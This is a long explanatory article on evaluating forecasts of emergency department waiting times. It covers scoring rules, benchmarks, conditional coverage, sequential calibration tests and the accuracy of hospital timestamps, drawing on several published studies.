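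Coverage alone would not have distinguished the forest from the best simple method. Arora and colleagues plotted the share of waits that fell below each of 11 forecast quantiles between 5% and 95%. The p-hour average, quantile regression and the forest all stayed close to the ideal line, while the four-hour average, the same-hour average and k-nearest neighbours did worse. The main article reports no interval widths, so it doesn't show directly how much sharper the forest's forecasts were. Since overall coverage was similar, the forest's lower CRPS probably comes mostly from telling patients with short waits apart from those with long ones.

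After the nurse's assessment, the forest's CRPS fell from 24.7 to 22.4 minutes, or 9%. The p-hour average, which uses no information about the patient, also improved, by 6%, so much of the forest's improvement reflects a shorter wait and a different group of patients. The forest's skill against the p-hour average rose from 12% to 15%, which is a better measure of what the nurse's findings and the new queue count added.

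### One number or three colours

Patients may care more about whether the quoted time was roughly right than about an average penalty. Arora and colleagues therefore counted how often each method's single-number forecast from registration was within 20, 40 and 60 minutes of the actual wait.

| Forecast | Within 20 minutes | Within 40 minutes | Within 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hour on previous days | 39.8% | 64.3% | 77.3% |
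| Last four hours | 37.3% | 63.7% | 78.2% |
| Last p hours | 32.4% | 62.6% | 78.7% |
| Quantile regression | 39.6% | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| Quantile regression forest | 36.9% | 67.6% | 83.4% |

The same-hour benchmark had the worst CRPS of the five methods, but its forecasts were most often within 20 minutes of the actual wait. The p-hour average had the best CRPS of the three rolling averages, yet its forecasts were least often within 20 minutes. The forest's forecasts were most often within 60 minutes.

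The hit rate is highest for a quote in the middle of the window that contains the most waits, which is well below the median when waits are right-skewed. In the busy hours of the example department, where waits are exponential with a mean of 120 minutes, the 40-minute window with the most patients runs from 0 to 40. Quoting 20 minutes therefore gives the highest hit rate, with 28% of patients waiting within 20 minutes of the quoted time, compared with 17% for quoting the median of 83 minutes. But 85% of patients would wait longer than the 20 minutes they were quoted, so a hospital that rewarded forecasters for this hit rate would encourage them to quote times that are too short for most patients.

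The colour scheme that Arora and colleagues propose is safer because it keeps the probabilities. It labels the three bands of John's forecast green (up to 45 minutes), amber (45 to 120) and red (over 120).

The *ranked probability score*, a version of the CRPS for ordered categories, adds up the Brier penalties at the two boundaries. John's wait was amber, so he started treatment after 45 minutes but by 120. The forecast gave him an 18% chance of starting by 45 minutes and a 62% chance of starting by 120, so the penalty is 0.18² + 0.38² = 0.177. (Some versions divide by the number of boundaries, which doesn't affect rankings.) If he had waited three hours, the penalty would have been 0.18² + 0.62² = 0.417. When the forecast is green, the penalty is larger for a red wait than for an amber one.

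The average score, multiplied by 100, was 15.2 for the forest, 15.7 for quantile regression, 17.2 for the p-hour average and 19.5 for the four-hour average. The forest's skill relative to the other three is again 3%, 12% and 22%, so these methods rank in the same order on the three colours as on the full distributions. Three classifiers trained to predict the colours directly scored between 15.6 and 16.1. The researchers trained at least two of them with extra weight on the rarer colours, which tends to inflate the forecast chances of those colours and therefore worsen a proper score.

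### Choosing between two hospitals

Arora and colleagues also simulated how 318 patients would choose between the Oxford and Banbury hospitals on 9 April 2018. They gave the patients random postcodes in the area because the real locations were confidential. When everyone went to the nearest hospital, 187 of the 214 patients who made their own way went to Oxford and waited 108 minutes on average. When patients compared the sums of expected travel and waiting times, the average waits at the two hospitals were 48 and 51 minutes. When they compared the full distributions, the averages were 39 and 40 minutes.

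These numbers are weak evidence of forecast accuracy, because nobody knows how long a patient would have waited at the other hospital. The simulation used the forest's own point forecasts as the true waits, so it treated any errors in them as correct. Arora and colleagues therefore say the figures should be used only to compare the ways of choosing a hospital. Even that comparison depends on the model correctly predicting how a change in the number of arrivals would affect waits.

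### Forecasting several hours ahead in Brisbane

Someone deciding whether to go to hospital this evening needs a forecast for hours ahead. In *Forecasting emergency department waiting time using a state space representation*, Trinh, Staib and Pak (2023) tested forecasts up to eight hours ahead at the Princess Alexandra Hospital in Brisbane. Their data covered less urgent patients in the waiting room from 1 January to 15 December 2020. They forecast the average wait of everyone who arrived in a given hour, rather than individual waits.

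A *state-space model* treats each observed average as an underlying level plus noise. The level moves gradually over time, and the model estimates how much of each new observation is a real change. More elaborate versions also let the noise grow and shrink, and allow for extreme values. The researchers compared 41 models, including the variants.

The best one-hour-ahead forecast had a root mean squared error about 9% lower than that of the rolling average. At eight hours, the best reduction was 21%. It is tempting to conclude that the models get better further ahead, but the errors themselves show something else. They are on the logarithmic scale, so they convert into ratios:

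| Forecast | Typical error, one hour ahead | Typical error, eight hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling average | factor of 2.1 | factor of 2.7 |
| Best one-hour state-space model | factor of 2.0 | factor of 2.6 |
| Calendar model | factor of 2.2 | factor of 2.2 |

The calendar model uses days of the week and ignores recent waits. Its error hardly changes with the horizon, while the rolling average gets much worse because the queue at noon contains little information about the queue at 20:00. The 21% improvement over the rolling average at eight hours therefore comes from the rolling average getting worse. A same-hour average would have been a fairer benchmark at that horizon and would probably have reduced the improvement.

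Trinh and colleagues didn't give the rolling average a distribution, so they compared the other models' predictive distributions with that of a basic state-space model. One hour ahead, the best model's average logarithmic score was 0.064 better than the basic model's, which means it typically gave about 7% more probability density to the observed waiting time. In their notation, the rolling average is a model with its error variance fixed at zero. Estimating that variance would have given it a distribution with almost no extra work.

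The test was short. Trinh and colleagues report 168 one-hour-ahead forecasts, a week's worth, but the dates they give cover five days in December. Those days fall in one season and one phase of the pandemic. One forecast had a 90% interval from 14 to 132 minutes, which is wide even for an hourly average. An interval for a single patient's wait would have to be wider, because individual waits vary more than the average of several.

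### Twelve Australian departments

Walker, Jiarpakdee and colleagues (2021) tested point forecasts on a much larger scale in *Emergency medicine patient wait time multivariable prediction models*. They used 1,930,609 visits to 12 emergency departments, ten in Melbourne and two in Queensland. They built the models on data from 2017 and 2018 and tested them on data from 2019. They measured the wait from triage to the first doctor or other provider, and included patients of every urgency.

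Walker and colleagues' rolling average used the last four patients seen, and windows of three to ten patients gave statistically indistinguishable results. They used a statistical test to group the methods at each hospital so that those in the same group differed negligibly in accuracy. Random forests and linear regression were in the top group at all 12 hospitals. The rolling average was also in the top group at five, where a model with 19 inputs was therefore not meaningfully more accurate. Walker and colleagues still advise hospitals against rolling averages, partly because these underestimated waits.

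The random forests' median absolute error ranged from 22.6 to 44.0 minutes, depending on the hospital. Patients and staff had asked for forecasts within 30 minutes of the actual wait, and the models achieved this between 40% and 63% of the time.

If a hospital tells every patient "zero minutes", each error equals the wait, so the median error equals the hospital's median wait. The median waits at the 12 hospitals ranged from 24 to 54 minutes, not far above the models' errors. Telling everyone the hospital's median wait would do at least as well as "zero minutes", because half of all patients wait less than the median and none of their errors can exceed it. The comparison with the models' errors is rough, since the ends of the two ranges may belong to different hospitals. It also partly reflects the choice of measure, because linear regression and random forests normally estimate the mean,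 while the median absolute error doesn't depend on how bad the worst half of the errors are. Still, the study would be more convincing if it had also tested a constant forecast.

The rolling average also did not use triage category, which had a median importance of 65% in the random forests, compared with 15% each for the hour of arrival and the average wait of recent patients. An average over the last four patients mixes the waits of urgent patients, who may have waited five minutes, with those of people who waited two hours for a sprained ankle. Comparing the models with an average of recent waits within each triage category would have shown how much they added beyond accounting for triage.

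Models didn't transfer well between hospitals. Walker and colleagues applied each hospital's random forest to the other 11, and in 97 of the 132 combinations the error was significantly higher than at the original hospital, by up to 39.6 minutes. In Oxfordshire, a single model for both hospitals did about as well as two separate ones, but it was trained on data from both and included the site as an input. A hospital that considers buying a forecast built elsewhere should therefore test it against a rolling average of its own waits, because skill at the seller's hospital is weak evidence of skill at the buyer's.

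### Earlier and newer studies

Earlier studies moved from describing distributions to predicting single numbers. Arora and colleagues report that Ding and colleagues used quantile regression in 2010 to estimate the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of waiting-room time. In 2012, Sun and colleagues predicted the median and the 95% quantile from information available at triage. According to Walker and colleagues, Sun's predictions had errors of 11.9 and 15.7 minutes for two triage categories at one hospital in Singapore. These errors are much smaller than the Australian ones, but separate models for each category and shorter or steadier waits could both help explain the difference.

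In 2016, Ang and colleagues introduced Q-Lasso, a linear regression that drops weak inputs and includes ratios from queueing theory, such as the number of patients waiting divided by the number of staff. They reported a mean squared error more than 30% lower than that of a rolling average. A 30% cut in mean squared error is a 16% cut in root mean squared error. The improvement in Oxford was about the same, with a root mean squared error of 51.0 minutes for Q-Lasso and 60.4 for the four-hour average.

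Newer work hasn't always used stronger benchmarks. Guo and colleagues predicted waits for blood tests, scans and other procedures at a children's hospital in Beijing, using 230,864 records from November 2024 to March 2025. The median wait was under five minutes. Their best models explained 88% to 93% of the variance in waits for laboratory tests, and 11% to 72% for scans and other examinations. Explained variance measures skill as the percentage by which a forecast lowers the mean squared error of a constant forecast. The only other baseline was linear regression with the same six inputs. The number of people in the queue was the most important input for most procedures, so the queue-length rule would have been a natural benchmark.

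Vural, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Forecasting Prototype for Emergency Department Boarding Time*, forecast how long admitted patients wait in the emergency department for a bed. They compared five neural-network methods with one another, and the two simple linear ones generally did best. Six hours ahead, the best model explained about 80% of the variance. But the hourly figure they predicted is an average over the patients then waiting for a bed, and its mean was more than ten hours, so many of the same patients must be counted hour after hour. A forecast that repeated the latest value might also explain much of the variance, so the 80% alone doesn't show how much the models improve on such a forecast.

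### What public tools report

Nova Scotia's health authority runs one of the more ambitious public tools for forecasting emergency department waits, launched in June 2023 (Global News, 2023, *Nova Scotia launches new online platform to share emergency room wait times*). According to *ED Wait Times Prediction Tool* (Newcombe, 2024), a presentation for health staff, the model uses hourly average waits to learn trends and seasonal patterns, some shared by all departments and some specific to each. It then gives a range of waits for each of the next 12 hours, rounded to 15 minutes.

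Nova Scotia Health's *Emergency Department Wait Times* gives only one accuracy figure, which is that 70% of patients see a doctor or nurse before the maximum time shown. The upper end of the range therefore works as a 70% quantile, and 30% of patients wait longer. The page doesn't give the share who wait less than the lower end. If that were also 30%, the range would cover only 40% of patients. The page also doesn't give the range's average width or compare the tool with a rolling average, so readers can't judge its skill. A constant upper limit, set at the time within which 70% of last year's patients were seen, could achieve the same 70% figure.

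The tool's aims also conflict. Newcombe says that the ranges should be narrow enough to be "separable across EDs", so that people can choose between departments. This helps if the waits really differ. But if two departments have similar waits, accurate ranges will overlap, and narrowing them until they separate would create a false difference.

It is also unclear whether the 70% figure still applies. Nova Scotia Health warned in its notice *Temporary Service Changes During Health Information System Launch* that a new record system could leave the tool delayed, outdated or unavailable around May 2026. It has since relaunched the tool for 14 departments and describes the predictions as the approximate current *average* time from registration to seeing a doctor or nurse. The 70% figure is undated, and a range for the average wait does not give the range of waits an individual patient can expect.

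ERstat publishes more detail. For hospitals that don't publish their waits, its typical error is a little over an hour, measured at hospitals left out of the model's training. It labels an interval "high confidence" if it is less than three hours wide and "low confidence" if it is more than six. For hospitals that do publish a wait, ERstat's methods page says the site takes the published figure and adds the change it expects over the next couple of hours, but elsewhere the same page says it makes no predictions for these hospitals. The page doesn't compare the adjusted figure's accuracy with that of the published figure alone, which is the obvious benchmark.

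### What information a fair benchmark needs

A benchmark should forecast the same wait, for the same patients and from the same moment, as the model it is compared with. In the Brisbane results, a rolling average is a strong benchmark one hour ahead but a weak one eight hours ahead. A benchmark for forecasts made when a patient arrives needs to include recent waits. If the forecast is made in the morning about the evening, the benchmark should use the usual waits at the hour being forecast.

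How much else the benchmark should include depends on what the hospital wants to find out. If it wants to know whether a new system is better than the sign already on the wall, the benchmark is whatever the sign shows. Testing whether a complicated method is worth the extra effort requires a benchmark with the same inputs as that method. Without one, the Oxford forest would seem responsible for several minutes of improvement that came from the queue data and that a linear model could also have achieved.

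The forecasting model and the rolling average should also be tuned with equal care. Arora and colleagues chose the window of their p-hour average to minimise squared error and tuned the forest to minimise absolute error, then compared both by CRPS. Choosing the window by CRPS might have made the average slightly stronger. They report that tuning made only a slight difference to the forest, so the forest probably gained little from the extra attention.

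Neither the model nor the rolling average may use information from after the forecast is made. This mistake is easy to make with historical data, where every wait is already complete. A rolling average at 20:00 can include only patients who have started treatment by then, not everyone who has arrived. The model's inputs can have the same problem. Guo and colleagues, for example, used the number of patients who registered in each hour. If that count covers the whole clock hour, a forecast for someone who checked in at 10:05 depends on people who registered at 10:50.

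A practical choice for most hospitals is a quantile regression with four inputs: the hour, the number of people waiting, the average of recent waits and, once a nurse has assigned it, the triage category. The Australian results suggest that so few inputs can be enough. When Walker and colleagues rebuilt their random forests with only the most important variables, the accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the full versions' accuracy. A regression of this size takes little effort to build and maintain, and it may still be more accurate than a new system that beats only the four-hour average.

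## Whether coverage on average is enough

A forecast with 90% coverage over a year can still be wrong for every patient in a particular group. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose predicted ranges are right for 95% of patients overall but always wrong for those under 25.

Coverage can differ widely between groups of patients in an emergency department. Delos Reyes, Capurro and Geard (2026), in *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models*, simulated a department in Boston and compared the simulated lengths of stay with real ones. The simulated ranges contained 79% of real stays overall, but 63% in the second most urgent triage category and 92% in the least urgent. The overall figure describes neither group well, although we can't tell which group's coverage was wrong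 because the ranges had no nominal level.

Some forecasters hold that average coverage is the most anyone can promise without assumptions about the waits. Others want a forecast to be right for patients with given features. Allen and colleagues call correct average coverage "a fairly weak requirement" and say it is often not enough for making decisions.

### What the average implies for one patient

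Average coverage does limit how low coverage can be for most patients. If 10% of waits fall outside their intervals, at most a fifth of patients can have more than a 50% chance of a miss, because a larger group would push the average above 10% by itself. At least 80% of patients therefore have coverage of 50% or more, which is a weak guarantee for someone who was told 90%. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) gives the general rule that if average coverage is 1 − α, at least a share 1 − δ of patients have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ.

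The guarantee is stronger if coverage varies little between patients. If its standard deviation is 5 percentage points, a second bound shows that at least 80% of patients have at least 80% coverage. But that variation is hard to measure. On two small data sets with 95% intervals, Colombo estimated the variance of coverage at between 0.007 and 0.015, but each local estimate of coverage came from only about five similar cases. Even if coverage were exactly 95% everywhere, chance would produce a variance of about 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.0095 in these estimates, so most of the measured variation may be noise.

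### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for every patient

If a forecast uses each patient's age in days and arrival time to the second, no earlier patient will match a new one exactly. Unless we assume that similar patients have similar waits, we can't learn anything about the new patient's wait from earlier records, and an interval that is guaranteed to be right has to include every possible wait.

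Vovk, in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), and Lei and Wasserman proved that if a method guarantees coverage for every possible patient and every possible distribution of waits, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every value of a continuous feature. The result doesn't apply to features that many patients share, such as triage category.

One compromise is to require 90% coverage only in groups that contain at least a tenth of patients. One way to achieve this is to give every patient a 99% interval. Only 1% of waits then fall outside their intervals, so even if all of these were in the same tenth of patients, coverage there would still be 90%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method with this guarantee can produce much narrower intervals. In the busy hours of the earlier example, moving from a 90% to a 99% interval would increase the width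 from 353 minutes to 635.

These proofs limit only what a forecaster can guarantee. A model with the right inputs may still have close to 90% coverage for nearly everyone, but the forecaster can't prove it without assuming something about the waits, for example that they change smoothly with age.

### Groups chosen in advance

Coverage guarantees become possible again when the hospital defines the groups in advance. It could sensibly group patients by hour of arrival, triage category, the number of people already waiting, and whether they came by ambulance. Mondrian conformal intervals provide these guarantees for groups that don't overlap, but a patient can belong to "Saturday night", "ambulance" and "category 3" at once.

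When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues give each patient the widest margin required by any group the patient belongs to. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) argues that this can be very slow to compute and can produce intervals far wider than necessary. A more practical method runs a quantile regression with one term for each group. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this method to groups that depend partly on the outcome, and shows that the error in each group's coverage shrinks with the square root of the number of patients per group. Halving the error takes four times as many patients per group, which is a good reason to keep the list of groups short.

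Allen and colleagues ask for calibration among patients who received similar forecasts, instead of patients with similar features, which avoids the impossibility proofs. But this check can't detect information that the forecast left out. The pooled forecast in the earlier example is perfectly calibrated in this sense, yet it is wrong in both quiet and busy hours. A hospital should check calibration in both kinds of group.

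An evaluation should also count waits above the interval separately from waits below it. The pooled 90% interval covers 88% of busy-hour waits, but 10% of those waits exceed the upper end, twice the intended 5%, and only 2% fall below the lower end. Patients are more likely to complain about waits above the interval than about waits below it.

### Why the groups can't depend on the outcome

Even a perfect forecast does badly on cases selected for their long waits. It is therefore unfair to judge forecasts by whether they predicted a terrible night, as managers naturally want to do afterwards. In the example, the correct 90% interval for busy hours runs from 6 to 359 minutes, but it covers only half of the waits longer than 276 minutes.

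Selecting cases this way also rewards exaggeration. *Forecaster's Dilemma* shows this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, in which about a third of the variance was predictable. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, and the unconditional forecaster always gave the long-run distribution. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast.

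| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% only | CRPS weighted towards high thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best on the highest 5% of outcomes. In the last column, which uses all the cases and gives weight only to high thresholds, the perfect forecaster ranks first again. The problem disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, but individual waits are not.

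The same problem affects plots of score against actual wait. For the correct busy-hour forecast, the CRPS is 60 minutes for a patient seen immediately, falls to 23 for a wait of 83 minutes (the median), and rises to 140 for a wait of five hours. No forecast made from the same information could have a better average score, but the curve might suggest to a reader that the model fails on long waits. Comparing two models on long waits alone is also unreliable, because the extremist would score better there.

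Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains the pattern with supermarket sales. Every product that sold nothing on a given day was over-forecast, because sales forecasts are never negative. Products with very high sales were mostly under-forecast, even if the forecasts were calibrated. Tichy recommends grouping cases by the forecast and comparing each group's average forecast with its average outcome. For waits, this means putting the *forecast* median on the horizontal axis.

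Any other groups should also depend only on what the forecaster knew at the time. They can be based on the number of people waiting at registration, for example, but not on the longest queue during the patient's visit. Coverage by triage category is a fair test only of forecasts made after the nurse's assessment. A forecast made at registration can't take account of that assessment, so even an ideal one will probably predict waits that are too long for the more urgent patients and too short for the less urgent ones.

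### How uncertain a coverage figure is

If 1,000 independent patients receive correct 90% intervals, the standard error of the measured coverage is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. The result should fall between about 88% and 92%.

But misses cluster on bad days. Suppose the hospital sees 200 patients a day and any two misses on the same day have a correlation of 0.05. The variance is then larger by a factor of

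1 + (200 − 1) × 0.05 = 10.95

and the standard error rises to about 3.1 points. Those 1,000 patients, who represent only five days, provide as much information as 91 independent ones. A measured coverage of 85% would look like clear evidence against the forecast under independence, but here it is well within the range of chance.

The standard error depends more on the number of days than on the number of patients. If the hospital instead picked 1,000 patients at random from a whole year, fewer than three per day, the standard error would be about 1.0 point. Using all 73,000 patients from the year would reduce it to 0.37.

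The true correlation is unknown, but the hospital can avoid estimating it by resampling whole days. From a year of data, the analyst draws 365 days at random, allowing repeats, keeps every patient from each chosen day, and calculates coverage. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a range for the true coverage. Each "day" should start at a quiet time such as 6am, because a midnight start would split many busy nights. If bad spells last several days, resampling whole weeks is safer.

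Differences in average score need the same care. The Diebold–Mariano test divides the average difference between two forecasts' scores by its standard error. Suppose one forecast's CRPS is 0.8 minutes lower, as the forest's was compared with quantile regression in Oxford, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of 6 minutes. Over 365 independent days, the test statistic is 2.5, well above the usual cut-off of 1.96. If consecutive days have a correlation of 0.3, the statistic falls to 2.0, only just above the cut-off.

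Weighting the score towards long waits may not make this test more sensitive. In the simulations in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, weighted scores generally detected differences no better than unweighted ones. Weighting changes what the test compares by putting more emphasis on long waits, so a hospital should use it only if it is interested mainly in those.

### Checking many groups

Dividing patients by 24 hours of the day, five triage categories and two modes of arrival gives 240 groups. If the forecasts are perfect and the hospital tests each group at the 5% level, about 12 groups will fail by chance. With 100 independent patients in each group, the worst group's coverage will typically be about 81%, so it will nearly always look alarming in a report that highlights it.

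The simplest protection is to test fewer groups and divide the 5% significance level by the number of groups. With ten groups, each test would use the 0.5% level.

To search more broadly, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, train a classifier to predict from a patient's features whether the outcome will fall inside the interval. If coverage is 90% for everyone, no classifier can do better on average than always predicting a 90% chance, so if one does better on new patients, coverage must vary from person to person.

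The size of the improvement also indicates how much coverage differs from 90% among patients. Suppose half of patients have 95% coverage and half have 85%. Always predicting 90% gives an average Brier penalty of 0.0900, while predicting the correct coverage for each half gives 0.0875. The difference of 0.0025 is the square of the 5-point gap. A real classifier usually won't predict each patient's coverage exactly, so its expected improvement is a lower bound on the average squared gap. A hospital could run the same check on the upper end of the interval alone, using a constant prediction of a 5% chance that the wait exceeds it.

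Braun and colleagues split the cases at random into training and test data for the classifier. With emergency waits, the classifier could then learn that one night went badly and "predict" the misses of other patients from that night. Keeping each day's patients in the same set avoids this problem. If the classifier finds no pattern in the misses, that is still weak evidence of good coverage, since a better classifier or more data might reveal one.

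### Calibration at different forecast lengths

Regression can also show where a forecast is wrong. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* develops this approach for quantiles and other summaries of a predictive distribution. To check the 90% quantile, the analyst sorts patients by their forecast quantile, from shortest to longest, and puts each in a separate group. Whenever a group's observed quantile is lower than the previous group's, the analyst merges the two and recalculates, stopping when the observed quantiles never fall as the forecast quantiles rise.

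A plot of the observed quantiles against the forecast ones should follow the diagonal. If patients whose forecast quantile was 200 minutes had an observed quantile of 240, the curve is 40 minutes above the diagonal at that point, and the hospital knows which forecasts to lengthen. This check detects the unfocused forecaster from the earlier simulation, even though its PIT histogram was flat.

The paper also splits miscalibration into two parts. Adding the same number of minutes to every forecast quantile would remove the first part, and the second is what remains. If short forecasts are too long and long forecasts too short, the first part can be zero while the second is large.

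The plot needs a band around the diagonal to show how far the curve could stray by chance. One method in the paper builds this band by shuffling the forecast errors among the cases, which assumes that errors are unrelated to the forecast. This assumption fails for waiting times because forecasts of longer waits usually have larger errors. Resampling whole days and redrawing the curve each time gives a more believable estimate of the curve's uncertainty.

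### Testing on later data

A random split of the records puts patients from the same bad night in both the training and the test data. The test data then resemble the training data more closely than future patients would, so coverage will probably look better than it would in use. A hospital should build the model on the earliest data, set the interval widths on the next stretch, and test on the latest. Arora and colleagues tested on the year after their training data, as did Walker and colleagues. A full year of test data is a sensible minimum, because a model tested only in summer may fail in January.

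Even if a rule had good coverage on last year's data, its coverage can fall when conditions change. With nine people ahead, the queue-length rule gave a 90% interval of 54 to 157 minutes. If one of five doctors leaves and the average gap between treatment starts rises from 10 minutes to 12.5, the same interval covers only 79% of waits, and 20% exceed the upper end. The count of people waiting is still accurate, but each person ahead now adds more time to the wait on average.

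Policy changes can do similar damage. If the hospital opens a separate stream for minor injuries, the patients left in the main queue will differ from those in the training data. A new triage guideline can change what "category 3" means without changing its name in the records.

Delos Reyes and colleagues used their simulated department to test how sudden surges in demand affect models that predict whether a stay will exceed four hours. They simulated four-day disasters with more arrivals, less capacity or slower work, and the models missed more of the long stays than under normal conditions. The models' inputs described only the patient, such as age, vital signs and urgency, so the models could not account for crowding. A waiting-time model that uses queue length as an input might perform better when arrivals increase, though the doctor example suggests that it could still fail when capacity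 falls.

### Tests that can run every day

If a hospital tests its forecasts every day at the 5% level and stops at the first significant result, its chance of a false alarm is much higher than 5%. The 5% figure applies to a single test run at a time fixed in advance.

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) solves this with *e-values*, which work like bets against the forecast. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecast is calibrated. The tester starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it by a new e-value after each outcome. If the forecast is calibrated, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often anyone checks.

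For example, to bet that a 90% interval misses 15% of waits, the tester multiplies the total by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 after each miss and by 0.85/0.90 = 0.944 after each hit. If the true miss rate is 10%, the expected multiplier is exactly 1. If it is 15%, the total tends to grow, reaching 100 after roughly 380 patients. Arnold and colleagues instead bet on the whole PIT distribution and use past PIT values to choose each bet.

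They applied the method to weather forecasts at 22 German stations, with about five years of test data. At Schwerin, the PIT histogram for wind gusts looked nearly flat over the whole period, but by the end of 2011 the running total had passed 10 million. The forecasts were biased one way until then and the other way afterwards, so the errors cancelled in the histogram. The total later fell almost to zero because the tester was still betting on the old bias. A hospital should therefore keep the whole history of the total, not just its latest value.

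At Heligoland, the temperature forecasts were biased from January to June but fairly well calibrated from July to December. The forecasters had fitted separate models for April to September and October to March, but those seasons didn't match the pattern of errors.

Late outcomes complicate the betting, as they do adaptive conformal intervals. When outcomes arrive h forecasts late, Arnold and colleagues run h separate bets in rotation and average their winnings. The alarm threshold then has to rise by a factor of about 2.7 × ln(h). If 30 patients arrive during a typical wait, the threshold rises from 100 to about 925, and each bet's winnings grow more slowly because it uses only one patient in 30.

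The delay also varies from patient to patient, which this method doesn't allow for. It is simpler to test about three patients a day, at varying hours and far enough apart that each has usually been seen before the next one's forecast is made. At that rate, it would take about four months to detect a miss rate of 15% instead of 10%. The ordinary monthly coverage figures would probably hint at this sooner, but without the same protection against false alarms.

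### Settling the question at one hospital

A hospital can often find out whether average coverage is enough by checking its forecasts against a year of later data. Before looking at the results, the hospital should list the groups that matter and decide how large an error it will tolerate. For example, it might choose ten groups and accept a 95% upper limit if no more than 7% of each group's waits exceed it.

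Suppose each group has 20 patients a day and the within-day correlation is again 0.05. After a year, the margin of error for each group's share of late waits is about 1 percentage point, after allowing for ten tests. A group with a true rate of 5% would usually pass, and one with a true rate of 10% would clearly fail. The hospital could give a failing group its own margin and test the new limits on the following months.

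Results for smaller groups will often be inconclusive. If a group has only one patient a day, the margin of error after a year is about 3 points, so with a measured rate of 6%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%. The hospital can merge that group with a similar one or wait for more data. Until then, it shouldn't tell those patients that the 95% applies to them in particular.

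## Whether hospital records show the waits patients had

Coverage is calculated from recorded waits, which may differ from patients' actual waits. If a doctor starts treating someone at 21:23 but enters 21:40, a forecast with an upper limit of 21:30 counts as a miss, although treatment began before the limit. If the doctor enters a time that is too early, a real miss can be counted as a correct forecast.

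A constant recording error is especially hard to notice. Suppose doctors always click "start treatment" 15 minutes before they reach the patient. A model fitted to those records will forecast waits that are 15 minutes too short, but its 90% intervals can still cover 90% of the recorded waits. To find the error, someone would have to time the waits independently of the records.

### What observers with watches found

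Most emergency department timestamps depend on someone typing or clicking. Michael Jay Bresler, an emergency physician quoted in *What if It's the EP's Word Against an EMR Timestamp?* (2017), notes in every chart that its times are those of the computer entry, "not necessarily the time the event occurred".

At Regions Hospital in St Paul, Minnesota, an observer noted the times of 901 movements by patients and staff. Gordon, Flottemesch and Asplin (2008), in *Accuracy of Staff-Initiated Emergency Department Tracking System Timestamps*, matched 686 of them to times that staff had entered. The median entry was only 1.8 minutes early, but the middle half ranged from 30.7 minutes early to 2.9 minutes late, so about a quarter were early by more than half an hour. Some of the largest gaps may be due to mistakes in matching. Even so, records like these are much better for comparing median waits between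 months than for judging a single patient's forecast.

In *Operational data integrity during electronic health record implementation in the ED*, Ward and colleagues (2013) followed 260 patients through a suburban American emergency department, 122 in the four weeks before it changed its record system and 138 in the four weeks after. Observers timed events with stopwatches set to an official clock. The table gives the share of records that differed from the observed time by more than ten minutes.

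| Time or interval | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Placed in a room | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| First seen by a clinician | 25.2% | 26.7% |
| From room to clinician | 27.7% | 38.0% |

The recorded start times of waits were fairly accurate, but about a quarter of the end times were badly wrong. *Length of stay as quality indicator in emergency departments*, which uses a German registry, also reports that admission times are usually very accurate but that departments differ over what counts as the "medical contact" that ends the wait.

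The rise from 27.7% to 38.0% could be due to chance, but the new system did shift the typical clinician time from one minute early to four minutes early. A model fitted to the old records would therefore seem to forecast waits about three minutes too long, even if actual waits had not changed.

Some of the inaccuracy probably arises because staff enter times from memory. Bradley, Barbosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering*, checked 1,217 event times entered by nurses in the operating rooms of a Wisconsin children's hospital and found that 17% were wrong by more than a minute. The error rate was 1.3% for entries made as the event happened, 27% for entries up to ten minutes late, and 38% for entries more than 20 minutes late. The nurses knew someone was observing them, so their usual accuracy may be lower. Operating rooms also differ from emergency departments,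 but late entry is common in both. In *Man vs machine in emergency medicine*, staff took 7.7 minutes on average to record vital signs by hand, compared with 0.6 minutes when a device sent them automatically.

Automatic timestamps are more consistent. Gordon and colleagues also matched 60 events to times from sensor badges worn by staff, and the middle half of the badge times were between 0.9 and 1.3 minutes early. At 101 clinic visits, *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* found that times in the computer's log were usually within about a minute of an observer's. But the log recorded when a doctor logged in, and a doctor may open a patient's record ten minutes before seeing the patient or half an hour after.

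Clocks add a smaller error when different devices record the start and end of a wait. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* (Goodwin, Eytan and colleagues, 2022) cites a video camera and a records server whose clocks drifted apart by about half a second an hour, or about a minute every five days. It also cites a survey in which about half of clinicians relied on wall clocks during emergencies and nearly as many used their own watches or phones.

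### Waiting before the clock starts

Many American hospitals record the time of triage as the time of arrival, which leaves out any wait for the triage nurse. *Waiting for Triage* (Houston, Sanchez and colleagues, 2014) measured this wait at a Boston hospital by having someone greet patients at the door whenever the triage stations were full, day or night. Over 11 months, 7,795 of 50,576 patients (15.4%) had to wait for triage. Their median wait was 11 minutes and the longest was 105 minutes.

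The unrecorded wait before triage grew with crowding. Among patients who queued, 12% waited more than ten minutes when five or fewer patients had arrived in the previous hour, and 68% did when 16 or more had arrived. A forecast that starts at triage therefore leaves out the most time in busy hours, when patients most need a good forecast. Measuring the forecast's coverage won't expose the gap, because the recorded wait leaves out the same minutes.

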